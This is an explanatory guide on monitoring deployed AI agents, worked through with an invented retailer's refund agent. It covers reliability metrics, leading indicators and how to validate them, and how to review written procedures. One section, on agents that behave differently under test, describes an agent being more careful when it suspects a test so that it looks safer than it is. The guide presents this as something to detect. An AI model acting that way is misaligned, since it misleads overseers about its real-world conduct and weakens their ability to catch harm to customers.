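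One faulty run can distort rates that count calls. Suppose the refund agent makes 3,000 calls a day across 500 runs, and 1% of the calls are retries. If a single run gets stuck and repeats a call 200 times, the retry rate jumps to about 7%, although the other 499 runs are unaffected. The share of runs with at least one retry would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Both figures are worth charting because a loop and a general slowdown of the payment tool need different repairs.

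Live recording doesn't prevent failures by itself. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) calls the tools that collect agents' logs and traces "inherently retrospective" because they gather data for later inspection and don't influence the agent while it runs. To stop a wrong payment, the retailer has to put the check in the payment tool or give someone a way to halt the agent.

### Measures after every run

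Some rules can only be checked once a run is over. The retailer can't tell from one call whether the agent recorded a reason for its decision. In an example about a bank's payments agent, *Policy Cards* defines a violation rate as the fraction of payment attempts whose final behaviour broke the declared policy, with a target of 1% over 30 days.

A rate that pools all the rules can hide a serious failure to follow one of them. The refund agent normally skips approval for 1% of the 25 large refunds it handles each day. If that rose to 20%, there would be five violations a day in 500 runs, or 1%, and the retailer would still meet the bank's target. The approval-rule check in the table avoids this because it divides violations by large refunds only.

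The violation rate covers rules that software can check, and a model judge can extend it to rules that need some interpretation. Given the trace and the warehouse record, a judge might notice within minutes that the coat never came back. It would be no better than a person at catching the impostor, because that trace looks correct. Judges also make mistakes, so their scores are estimates of the error rate, not counts of known errors.

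### Scheduled tests

Tests on made-up cases cover no real customers, but the tester knows the right answer in advance and can repeat a case as often as necessary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses repetition to measure how an agent behaves separately from how often it succeeds. Its twelve measures adapt ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and each is scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

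| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
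| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | accuracy with deliberate tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | the same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Wording | the same ratio with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
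| Predictability | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violating tasks (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

Outcome consistency measures how little an agent's results vary when it repeats a task. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the outcomes' variance, p(1 − p), to its largest possible value, 0.25. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the variance is 0.16, which is 64% of the maximum, so the score is 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little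 without the success rate.

The paper's appendix has an example similar to the invented retailer's, in which an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times, for a score of 0.04. Two customers in identical circumstances could get different answers, which creates some legal risk for the airline. In another of the paper's examples, two agents are both right 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, so its operator can find the other 40% and assign them to people. The other succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so its operator can't tell which tasks to reassign.

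An inconsistent agent's consistency score is inflated when it is measured over only a few runs. With five runs, as Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent that decides by coin toss would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five tosses can't split evenly and sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0. They also acknowledge that an earlier preprint contained an incorrect formula for outcome consistency, so anyone who copied it from an early version should check it.

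The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance such as web research, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers reworded every task five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

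Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed, but some did noticeably worse when a request was merely reworded. Calibration improved in recent models. The most recent ones also broke far fewer rules on the customer-service tasks, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

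These results support testing for reliability separately, at least on hard tasks, but they come from only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. A model judge graded the safety measures. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the customer-service test's original 50 tasks. Removing those tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The retailer should therefore check its expected answers before it blames the agent for a failed test.

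The measures may also be less useful for an agent that is already accurate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that capable models are sure to be reliable only near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic benchmarks. The invented refund agent is right in 98% of cases, so its outcome consistency is at least 0.92, whether its errors are random or always fall on the same kind of request. The retailer would learn more by rerunning each failed test case several times. If the errors are random, most repeats will succeed. A case that fails every time points to a fixed fault in the procedure or the model, which staff can look for in the trace.

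The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm. The combined safety score partly shares this problem. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with severe violations in 1%.

### Late outcomes

Complaints, reversed decisions, audits and incident reports show what happened to real customers, so none of the faster measures can fully replace them. These records also tend to be incomplete. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite research which found that correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. A participant in one of their workshops expected people to ignore automatic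 surveys unless they were unhappy.

This bias hides the refund agent's overpayments, because overpaid customers rarely complain. If four of the ten daily errors are wrong refusals, complaints will rarely reveal more than four errors, and a falling complaint rate may only mean that the agent is approving too many refunds.

Timing also distorts the figures. A chart of complaints by decision date always seems to improve in the most recent weeks, because some of those customers have yet to complain. The retailer can compare weeks fairly by counting only the complaints that arrive within a fixed period after each decision, such as 21 days. The figures then arrive three weeks late, and if the agent has changed in the meantime, they describe an older version.

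An audit can find errors in both directions because the auditor, not the customer, chooses the cases. But audit samples are small. In a monthly audit of 100 random decisions, the retailer should expect to find two errors and has a 13% chance of finding none.

### Several delays in one specification

A monitoring plan can combine measures from several of these groups, as *Policy Cards* does in its example of an agent that sorts patients by urgency. Detectors check each case as it comes in and respond if the agent's confidence is below 0.8, any vital sign is missing, the patient has a red-flag symptom, or the intake takes longer than 300 seconds. A clinical governance board reviews the monitoring every 14 days. Two targets cover 30 days. One is the 15-minute handover to a clinician described earlier, and the other is that clinicians should later judge at least 90% of escalations to have been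 warranted.

Under the plan, a missing vital sign triggers a detector and an escalation to a person. A triage decision made without vital signs counts as a critical failure and starts the procedure for reversing the latest change. The detector can therefore act as a leading indicator of the critical failure. If it detects many missing values and no patient is triaged without them, the escalation step is working.

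The 90% target counts only the cases that the agent escalated, so an agent could reach it by escalating only the most obvious emergencies. Clinicians would also need to review some cases that the agent handled as routine, and the example sets no target for those.

The specification also requires the operator to keep logs for 365 days, compared with 90 days for the bank's payments agent. Its checking software rejects a plan that would delete logs before the next scheduled review. This is a sensible minimum, but logs may have to be kept longer when outcomes arrive late. If the invented retailer kept traces for 30 days and finished its monthly comparison six days after the month ended, it would already have deleted the traces from the first six days, about a fifth of the month's total.

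### How much delay is acceptable

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) lists three factors that determine how much an agent needs real-time detection. Stakes are how serious a failure could be, and they are higher when an agent accesses financial data than when it schedules a meeting. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action, which is hard for payments, deletions and sent messages but easy in a test environment. Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. Failures are more likely to be subtle or to spread when an agent can, for example, choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions.

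The framework ranks situations, but the organisation has to set the actual delay. For reversible actions, the detection delay and the time to act must together be shorter than the period in which the action can still be undone. If a refund takes an hour to leave the bank and an employee needs 15 minutes to cancel it, a warning after 50 minutes is too late. Irreversible actions have to be checked before they are taken. A company can sometimes create or extend the period for undoing an action by delaying when it takes effect. If the retailer held refunds above 100 dollars for a day, it would have a day to find mistakes, but honest customers would wait longer for their money.

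Delays in detection matter most for faults that persist. Suppose a bad update raises the refund agent's errors from ten a day to 33, and each error costs 80 dollars. The extra errors would cost 1,840 dollars a day. If managers will accept a loss of no more than 4,000 dollars from any one update, someone has to find and fix the fault within about two days. At the present delay of 21 days, the fault would cost about 39,000 dollars before anyone noticed it.

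Partnership on AI lists payments as irreversible and access to financial data as high-stakes, which would put the whole refund agent in the most demanding class. That classification seems too coarse for deciding where to spend money on monitoring. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund use the same tool, but only the second justifies making the customer wait for a review. The retailer would do better to apply the framework to each type of action rather than to the whole agent.

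### What monitoring costs

Partnership on AI warns that live monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. The main costs are keeping logs, checking them automatically, and having people review what the checks find.

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. Storing and processing logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and other companies would hold much of the information anyway. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) are more optimistic in *AgentTrace*. Their tool records an agent's operations, reasoning and context as it runs, with what they call minimal overhead. The two views are compatible, because a tool can barely slow each task while the stored data still accumulate.

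For automatic checking, Srikumar and Nguyen cite the filters that Anthropic uses to detect policy violations in its models' outputs. These originally added 23% to the compute required, and Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. The same design would suit the refund agent, with simple rules for every run and a model judge for the runs they flag. But simple rules would tend to pass a wrong refund with a normal-looking trace, and the judge would then never check it, so the retailer should also send the judge a random sample of unflagged runs.

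Human review is the hardest part to expand. If reading a trace takes five minutes, reading all 500 from one day would take about 42 hours. Even 30 false alarms a day would take two and a half hours. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout and that staff routinely miss critical signals.

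They recommend that companies monitor high-stakes uses more heavily and sample the rest, as network engineers do when they log one data packet in a thousand. Random sampling works for common errors. If staff read 50 of the retailer's 500 daily traces, they should see about one wrong decision a day, enough to track the rate from month to month. But it works poorly for rare failures, such as the refund agent skipping an approval. That happens about once every four days, so a 10% sample would include one only about every 40 days. Checking all 25 large refunds each day would take fewer checks and find every skipped approval.

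### How often to check

There is no standard yet for how often an organisation should monitor an agent. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to particular events, what should trigger a new evaluation, and when evaluations can stop. One workshop participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

The NIST team gathered these questions at three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 staff of federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people, including model developers, companies that use AI, evaluators and academics. (These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) The team took notes rather than recordings, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. They did the same with excerpts from 87 papers found through experts' suggestions, searches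 and citations, with a cutoff in June 2025. This method can identify what practitioners were unsure about, but not which cadence works best. The evidence is also older than much of the work on agents cited here.

The retailer could spread its weekly test of 300 cases over seven days, with about 43 cases a day and a daily tolerance of three errors. If an update raised the errors from 6 to 20 in 300, each daily test would have about a 32% chance of exceeding the tolerance. Assuming the update could arrive at any time in the week, the retailer would discover the fault after 2.6 days on average, compared with about 3.8 days for the single weekly test with its tolerance of 12. This is a modest gain for seven times as many test dates, and false alarms would rise from one every two or three years to about four a year.

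If the retailer ran all 300 cases on the day of the update, it would have a 96% chance of finding the same fault that day. For faults that arrive with an update, it is therefore better to test at each update than on a fixed schedule. Other faults, such as those caused by a gradual change in what customers ask for, come with no event that could trigger a test, so the retailer still needs the weekly test.

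## Testing whether a leading indicator predicts failures

So far the invented retailer has only assumed that bad results in its weekly test go with more wrong decisions for real customers. It can check that assumption largely with records it already keeps. For an agent that handles hundreds of cases a day, the check may take only two or three months, mostly because failures need time to come to light. It has six steps:

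1. Name the failure, and how soon after the warning it should happen.
2. Fix the indicator and its threshold before looking at any results.
3. Record every warning and every failure with the time at which it happened.
4. Calculate the results on a later period that played no part in choosing the indicator.
5. Compare them with a simple baseline, such as last week's failure rate.
6. Test whether acting on the warning reduces failures.

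### Setting up the test

The definition of failure needs the most thought. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if the AI system reached it through unsound reasoning, and counts it as a success when a system that lacks information hands the case to a person. Suppose the retailer wants to test a warning that appears whenever the agent decides a request without completing the procedure's steps in order. Under this strict definition, a skipped step could itself be a failure. The warning would then predict those failures perfectly, but only because the two were the same event. The retailer therefore counts a failure only when the decision was wrong, whatever steps led to it.

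Evaluators should also test an indicator against a specific type of failure. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis of 15 years of data from ten construction organisations, in which the rate of recordable injuries did not correlate with the rate of deaths. Similarly, a warning that predicts 80-dollar overpayments may not predict large frauds.

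The retailer has to choose the indicator before testing it, because anyone who tries enough candidates will find one that seems to work. *Analyzing construction safety through time series methods* (Cao and Goh, 2019) looked for predictors of accidents in the records of a Singapore construction company. On one railway project, it tested 19 indicators at three time lags each, which makes 57 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about three would pass by chance even if no indicator predicted accidents. Seven passed, so some may well be real predictors, but we can't tell which from the figures. The retailer could search March's cases for promising warnings, choose one, and test it on April's.

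The date on each record matters because staff correct records later. If someone fills in a missing step on Friday, Monday's warning has to stay unchanged. The retailer should also note which version of the agent handled each case, since Pan and colleagues warn that evidence may no longer be valid when the model, prompt or tools change.

For a weekly indicator, the natural baseline is the latest known failure rate, which in this example is at least three weeks old. For a warning about single cases, the baseline could be a rule that takes no extra work to apply, such as marking the largest refunds.

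### Precision, recall, lift and lead time

In four weeks the agent decides 14,000 requests, and the warning marks 1,000 of them.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Not marked | 195 | 12,805 | 13,000 |
| All | 315 | 13,685 | 14,000 |

Precision is the share of marked cases that failed, here 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%. Recall is the share of failures that the warning marked, here 120 ÷ 315, or 38%. With this many cases, chance could move precision by about two percentage points either way and recall by about five.

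Lift is the precision divided by the overall failure rate. That rate is 2.25%, so the lift is 5.3, and reading marked cases will turn up 5.3 times as many failures as reading the same number of cases at random. Lift is easily confused with the failure rate of marked cases divided by that of unmarked cases. That ratio is 8, because unmarked cases fail 1.5% of the time.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the warning classified correctly, is a poor measure when failures are rare. This warning classified about 92% of cases correctly, but a warning that never appeared would classify about 98% correctly without catching any failures.

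Lead time is the time between the warning and the failure. If the warning appears when the agent decides to make a payment and the payment leaves 40 seconds later, the lead time is 40 seconds. Measuring to the date the retailer discovers the error would add the 21-day detection delay and make the warning look far more useful than it is. A person needs more than 40 seconds to read a trace, so the retailer would have to hold marked payments until someone had read their traces.

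The way staff look for failures can distort all of these figures except lead time. Suppose they check marked cases thoroughly and find all 120 errors, but find only half of the 195 errors in the rest. Recall would seem to be 55% instead of 38%, and marked cases would seem to fail 16 times as often as the rest. The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know which cases the warning marked. Waiting longer helps catch errors that surface late, but some errors never surface.

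### What the warnings cost and catch

At five minutes per trace, reading all 1,000 marked cases would take about 83 hours, or three hours a day. If a reviewer costs 30 dollars an hour and each error costs 80 dollars, the retailer would spend 2,500 dollars to prevent up to 9,600 dollars of losses. The review would also delay correct decisions for 880 customers and miss 195 errors.

Each review costs 2.50 dollars, so it saves money on average if the chance of an error is above about 3%. The chance is well above that level for marked cases and below it for unmarked ones. Reviewing the 13,000 unmarked cases would cost 32,500 dollars and save at most 15,600. The warning is therefore useful even though seven out of eight marked cases contain no error, because it identifies the cases worth reviewing.

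The new warning may be less useful when compared with a baseline. If marking the 1,000 largest refunds would have caught 50 errors, the warning catches only 70 more. A random 1,000 refunds would have contained about 22 errors.

### Prediction is not causation

The figures don't show that skipping steps causes errors. Perhaps both happen on difficult requests, such as those about partly returned orders. If so, forcing the agent to complete every step would remove the warnings without preventing the errors.

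The retailer needs only a reliable association between skipped steps and errors to decide which cases a person should read, but it needs evidence that skipping steps causes errors to justify changing the agent so that the warning no longer appears. It can get some of that evidence without risk to customers by rerunning past requests, with the tool results recorded at the time, on a test copy that must take the steps in order. If the error rate on those requests doesn't fall, the skipped steps were probably a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

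Comparing failures before and after a change gives weaker evidence, because managers tend to act after an unusually bad week, and the next week is usually better whatever they do.

### When prevention hides the evidence

A useful warning can seem to lose its value once people act on it. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 marked cases and correct 108 of the 120 errors. Then 12 of the marked cases, or 1.2%, end in failure, compared with 1.5% of unmarked cases. Someone who saw only the final outcomes might conclude that the warning marked the safer requests and that the reviews wasted money.

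One remedy is to count near misses. If reviewers record the agent's original decision whenever they overrule it, the retailer can add the 108 corrected errors to the 12 that got through and calculate the true precision of 12%. This count depends on the reviewers' judgement. They know that the warning marked these cases and may overrule correct decisions, so a second person should check a sample.

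Randomisation gives stronger evidence where the stakes are low enough to allow it. The retailer could let a random half of its marked small refunds go through without review and compare the final outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 12% to 6%, it would need about 350 cases in each group, or roughly three weeks' worth of marked refunds if most are small. After that, it could leave a smaller random group unreviewed to check that the warning still predicts errors. At a 12% error rate, 200 unreviewed refunds of up to 50 dollars would contain about 24 errors, which would cost no more than 1,200 dollars in total. These errors include both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals harm customers, so the retailer should correct them once it has recorded the outcome.

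Deliberately withholding a safeguard would be wrong for large payments or for an agent that sorts patients. An organisation can instead introduce the safeguard in stages. For example, it might start reviewing marked cases for clothing in May and for electronics in June, and compare the two groups' results for May. Both groups eventually get the safeguard, and organisations often lack the staff to start everywhere at once. The comparison is less reliable than a random one because something else may also change for clothing in May.

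### What workplace-safety studies found

Safety researchers have tested leading indicators against later accidents for years, though seldom with experiments. An influential study by Lingard, Hallowell and colleagues (2017) used five years of records from one large infrastructure project. According to *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), the study found that the number of toolbox talks (short safety meetings on site), observations of workers' behaviour and audit results all predicted later injury rates. But injury rates also predicted later changes in the number of talks, audits, observations and reviews of procedures.

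When a leading indicator and failures influence each other, a simple correlation between them is hard to interpret. If the retailer's managers order extra reviews of procedures after every bad month, reviews and errors will rise together even if the reviews work. To separate the two directions, Lingard's team used the Granger causality test, which checks whether a forecast of one series from its own past values improves when the past values of the other are added. Despite its name, the test does not establish that one series causes the other.

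Yorio and colleagues then examined 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017, adjusting for hours worked. Each additional near miss in one year was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident in the next. A fatal accident was also associated with 67% more reported near misses the following year. Mines may have become more dangerous after a death, or started to report near misses more carefully.

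These results support counting near misses, but the association is too weak for the count to work as a warning on its own. The paper's averages imply that a mine had a fatal accident in roughly one year out of 400. Ten extra near misses would raise the odds by about a third, so a mine at average risk would still have a more than 99% chance of no deaths in the next year. With data on tens of thousands of mines, an indicator can be statistically significant and still have very low precision.

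Cao and Goh's construction study is a better model for the retailer because it held back the last three months of data on each project and included a baseline. They forecast monthly accidents on five projects, first from past accidents alone and then with selected safety indicators added. The table shows the typical forecasting error in accidents per month, so lower is better.

| Project | Past accidents only | With indicators, statistical model | With indicators, neural network |
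|---|---|---|---|
| Railway 1 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Railway 2 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| Redevelopment 1 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| Redevelopment 2 | 1.72 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| Alterations | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.86 |

The statistical model clearly beat the baseline on three projects, tied on one and lost on one. On every project, including the one where it lost, it explained at least 66% of the variation in the data used to build it, so its fit to past data was a poor guide to its forecasting accuracy. The test covered only three months, which is very short. The baseline also has exactly the same error, 1.717, on two unrelated projects, which could be a copying mistake.

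Which indicators were useful also differed between projects, even within one company. Inspection scores for mobile scaffolds helped on three of the five projects, and scores for hazardous materials helped on only one. The retailer has a similar reason to test a warning separately for each kind of task before relying on it.

*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of indicator at 31 utility and construction organisations. Trained observers scored the safety briefings that crews hold before a job, and recorded the share of high-energy hazards, such as suspended loads, with a safeguard that would work even if someone made a mistake. Each additional percentage point of hazards with such a safeguard was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths over the next four months. Better briefings were associated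 with more serious injuries and deaths, possibly because firms with formal briefings also report injuries more consistently.

There is only thin evidence that checking the safeguards themselves works better than judging the activity around them. The firms recorded 106 serious injuries and deaths in 22 months, so the four months of follow-up probably contained only about 20. Firms with more safeguards in place also had more injuries that led to restricted work or a change of job, which is hard to explain if the safeguards were simply making work safer. Firms with higher injury rates later held worse briefings, which the researchers regard as a challenge to what Lingard's team found about how companies respond to injuries.

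The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissioned the broadest review, by Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues. They found 48 studies published since 2010 that compared leading indicators with safety outcomes. All but one reported a benefit, but the reviewers accepted only 27 as evidence of an association, partly because many of the others had not tested whether chance could explain the result. All the studies were observational, with no controlled comparisons. Of the 48 studies, the reviewers rated 27 at moderate risk of bias, 14 at high risk and only seven at low risk.

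A study of Canadian firms, some of which had been audited twice, shows why an indicator is worth testing twice. It compared the firms' audit scores with their injury claims. Most of the correlations were not significant, and the few significant ones differed between the first audit and the second.

The reviewers concluded that leading indicators are currently most valuable when an organisation tailors them to its own key controls and evaluates them itself. That is hard for a single building company, because it is likely to have too little data. *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019) suggests that studies of many employers are more likely to have enough data to show an association. The retailer in the worked example has enough data of its own for common errors, because its refund agent made 315 errors in four weeks. Like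 the building company, it has too little data for rare failures, such as a large fraud that happens once in two years.

### Gaming and performance pay

An indicator that predicts failures may stop doing so once people have a reason to improve the figure. Hopkins warns in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that attaching consequences to an indicator gives people an incentive to manage the measure instead of safety. He considers activity measures the easiest to distort. Without lying, a manager whose bonus depends on how many people receive training can shorten the course, and one who must close a certain number of audit actions can close them less thoroughly. But understating how often equipment fails usually requires dishonesty, so Hopkins thinks failure rates are safer to reward.

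Even a small incentive can have a large effect, as it did at BP's Texas City refinery. For most of the workforce, cost-cutting determined half of the bonus and safety, measured by injuries, only a tenth. Yet before the 2005 explosion, the reported injury rate was a third of the industry average. Three people died at the site in 2004, but the official rate left out deaths, and BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce that year because the rate had improved. Hopkins suggests that bonuses also work as praise, which may be why even a small one drew so much attention to injuries.

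The Baker panel wanted a significant part of pay at BP's refineries to depend on process safety. Hopkins agreed in principle but advised extreme care with activity measures. He thought each senior manager's targets should cover things the manager can influence. When an activity measure is poor, Hopkins would first ask why, since the staff may lack the time to do the work.

Failure counts can also be distorted. Bayona and colleagues note that companies tend to under-report injuries when incentives depend on injury counts. *The use and abuse of safety indicators in construction* (Oswald, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) drew on 32 interviews and a survey at 12 Australian building sites, and concluded that the industry's common indicators can be manipulated and misinterpreted. If the retailer wants to reward its head of customer service for fewer wrong refunds, the finance department should choose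 the cases to audit and count the errors. A bonus for reviewing procedures on time would mainly encourage quick reviews.

Gaming can also happen without incentive or intention. Suppose the retailer's developers try ten equally good versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one with the fewest errors on 300 test cases. Each version would make six errors on average, but the winner would probably make about three by luck. Errors would appear to have halved, but real customers would notice no difference. Testing the winner again on 300 new cases avoids this mistake. Repeating the whole validation after a few months also helps, particularly if the indicator now affects someone's pay or decides which updates go live.

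### Agents that behave differently under test

An AI agent may behave differently in a test than in real use. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Monitoring in real use may not fully make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that pre-release testing indicates a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

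In the retailer's case, an update might cause the agent to skip approval for 10% of real refunds above 200 dollars but only 1% of the made-up ones in the weekly test. The test of 300 requests would show about three failures, below the tolerance of eight, while the agent paid two or three real refunds a day without approval. The live count of unapproved payments would show the problem, but only after the agent had paid those refunds.

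The indicator fails when the gap between tests and real use changes from one model to the next, because a better test result may then mean only that the new model recognises tests more often. A constant gap would do less harm. If the agent always made half as many errors in tests as in real use, the retailer could double the test result to estimate the real error rate, and a rise would still be a warning.

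The retailer can look for such a gap by rerunning a week of real requests on the test copy, with the tool results that the agent originally received. An agent that made 70 errors on 3,500 live requests should make about 70 again, though not necessarily on the same ones. If it makes only 30, the test setting is changing its behaviour, and the retailer should make its tests look more like real work, for instance by sending test requests through the live system with payment disabled. A result near 70 suggests that the agent handles ordinary refunds the same way in tests as in live use. It is weaker evidence about rare and suspicious requests, which a model may more easily recognise as tests.

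## Reviewing procedures and testing the review

An agent can follow a bad instruction exactly as written, so an organisation has to check its written procedures as well as its agent. HSE does this for its chemical storage site. It says a good operating procedure covers the right tasks in enough detail, is easy to understand, and is up to date. HSE considered a leading indicator for each quality but kept only the one for being up to date, the percentage of procedures "reviewed and revised within the designated period". The matching lagging indicator counts product transfers that went wrong because a procedure was incorrect or unclear.

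HSE discarded scope and clarity as indicators because a company should check them once, before introducing a procedure, and can't usefully monitor them afterwards. For an AI agent, both the indicator HSE kept and its reason for discarding the others have problems.

### What "reviewed on time" proves

HSE chose this indicator because, it said, no other indicator measures a procedure's quality once the procedure is in use. But it measures activity, so it shows only that a review took place. If the invented retailer's head of customer service skims the refund procedure on the last day of the quarter and changes the date at the top, the figure is still 100%. When HSE chose indicators for emergency plans, it rejected a similar measure, the share of exercises completed on schedule, because that figure doesn't show whether the plan works.

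Software projects provide some evidence of how little a review can involve. Many developers now keep a text file in each project with instructions for coding agents (AI agents that write software). *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to such files in 2,246 projects. Another person or an AI reviewer had commented on about 75% of the changes, but only about 28% had received a comment that made a real point about the instructions. In 949 cases the reviewers had discussed only other parts of the change, which is understandable because 69% of the changes also altered other files.

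A company that counted reviews would have reported 75%. The true share of changes with a real review is probably even lower than in the sample, which left out changes without comments from anyone but the author.

### Whether one check of clarity is enough

HSE's argument for a single check assumes that a clear text stays clear. But clarity also depends on the reader, and a company changes the reader whenever it changes the agent's model. HSE accepts similar reasoning for equipment. It recommends checking critical equipment against current design standards from time to time, because the standards may have changed even if the equipment hasn't. (It also lists this check among those it rejected, apparently by mistake.)

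Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how model updates affect compliance when the prompt stays the same. They collected 60 requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, then compared how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met them when prompts stated only some. When a prompt left a requirement out, compliance with it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of comparisons, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim.

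A procedure can work for months because the model happens to do what the author meant, and then fail after an update. The models met 41% of the unstated requirements almost every time, but only 23% of those that applied in particular circumstances. Exceptions to a refund rule are requirements of that kind.

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may guess better. They may also follow outdated instructions too readily. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave two coding agents outdated instruction files that contradicted the project's code. Claude Code followed the file in 86% of its choices and Codex CLI in 94%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but still mostly followed the file in those runs. An experienced employee might ignore a rule that everyone knows is out of date, but a company can't count on an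 agent to do so.

HSE is right that a careful first check is worthwhile, since stated requirements held up better through updates than unstated ones. But models followed requirements less reliably when one prompt stated many of them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, the models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o followed them 85% of the time and Llama 3.3 followed them 80% of the time. The retailer needs to repeat its checks of scope and clarity, at least when the model changes.

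### Six questions for a review

A review produces a check result only if it looks for specific defects and counts them. The table lists six questions for the invented refund procedure.

| Question | How to check | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rule cover each common type of case? | Sort 200 recent requests by the rule that decides them | 12 requests involve gifts, which no rule mentions |
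| Do the procedure and the policies agree? | Compare each instruction to pay with each limit | "Refund damaged items at once" conflicts with the 200-dollar approval rule |
| Does each term have one meaning? | List the words that a newcomer would ask about | "Unused" may or may not include clothes tried on at home |
| Does each rule state its exceptions? | Ask experienced staff when they would depart from it | Staff never refund final-sale items, but the rule doesn't mention them |
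| Can the agent's tools carry out each step? | Match each step to a tool | "Check the photo", when the agent can't open images |
| Do independent reviewers reach the same decisions? | Have two people decide 30 cases from the text alone | They disagree on six |

If three of the procedure's 20 rules have a defect, the check result is "3 of 20 rules failed". The retailer can report the on-time figure beside it.

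Most of these questions have counterparts in published work. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, applied four tests to each clause of the policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The tests check whether the clause covers the situation, settles borderline cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and relies on anything unstated. Cao found 17 gaps this way before looking at any agent's behaviour. Contradictions matter because an agent may not report them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules.

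*PolicyBank* (2026) describes a less obvious defect, in which the agent reads a list as complete when the procedure's author meant it as examples. If the refund procedure allows late returns "for illness or bereavement", the agent may refuse a customer whose house flooded.

A type of case that makes up one request in 500 has a 67% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200, so the reviewers should also look through complaints and past disputes.

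Reviewers from the same department may agree only because they share knowledge that the text leaves out. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) includes a clinic's procedure that tells staff to verify a patient's insurance in two steps, without explaining how to do this or why it must be done twice. Staff who know the clinic might not notice the gap. At least one of the retailer's reviewers should therefore come from another department.

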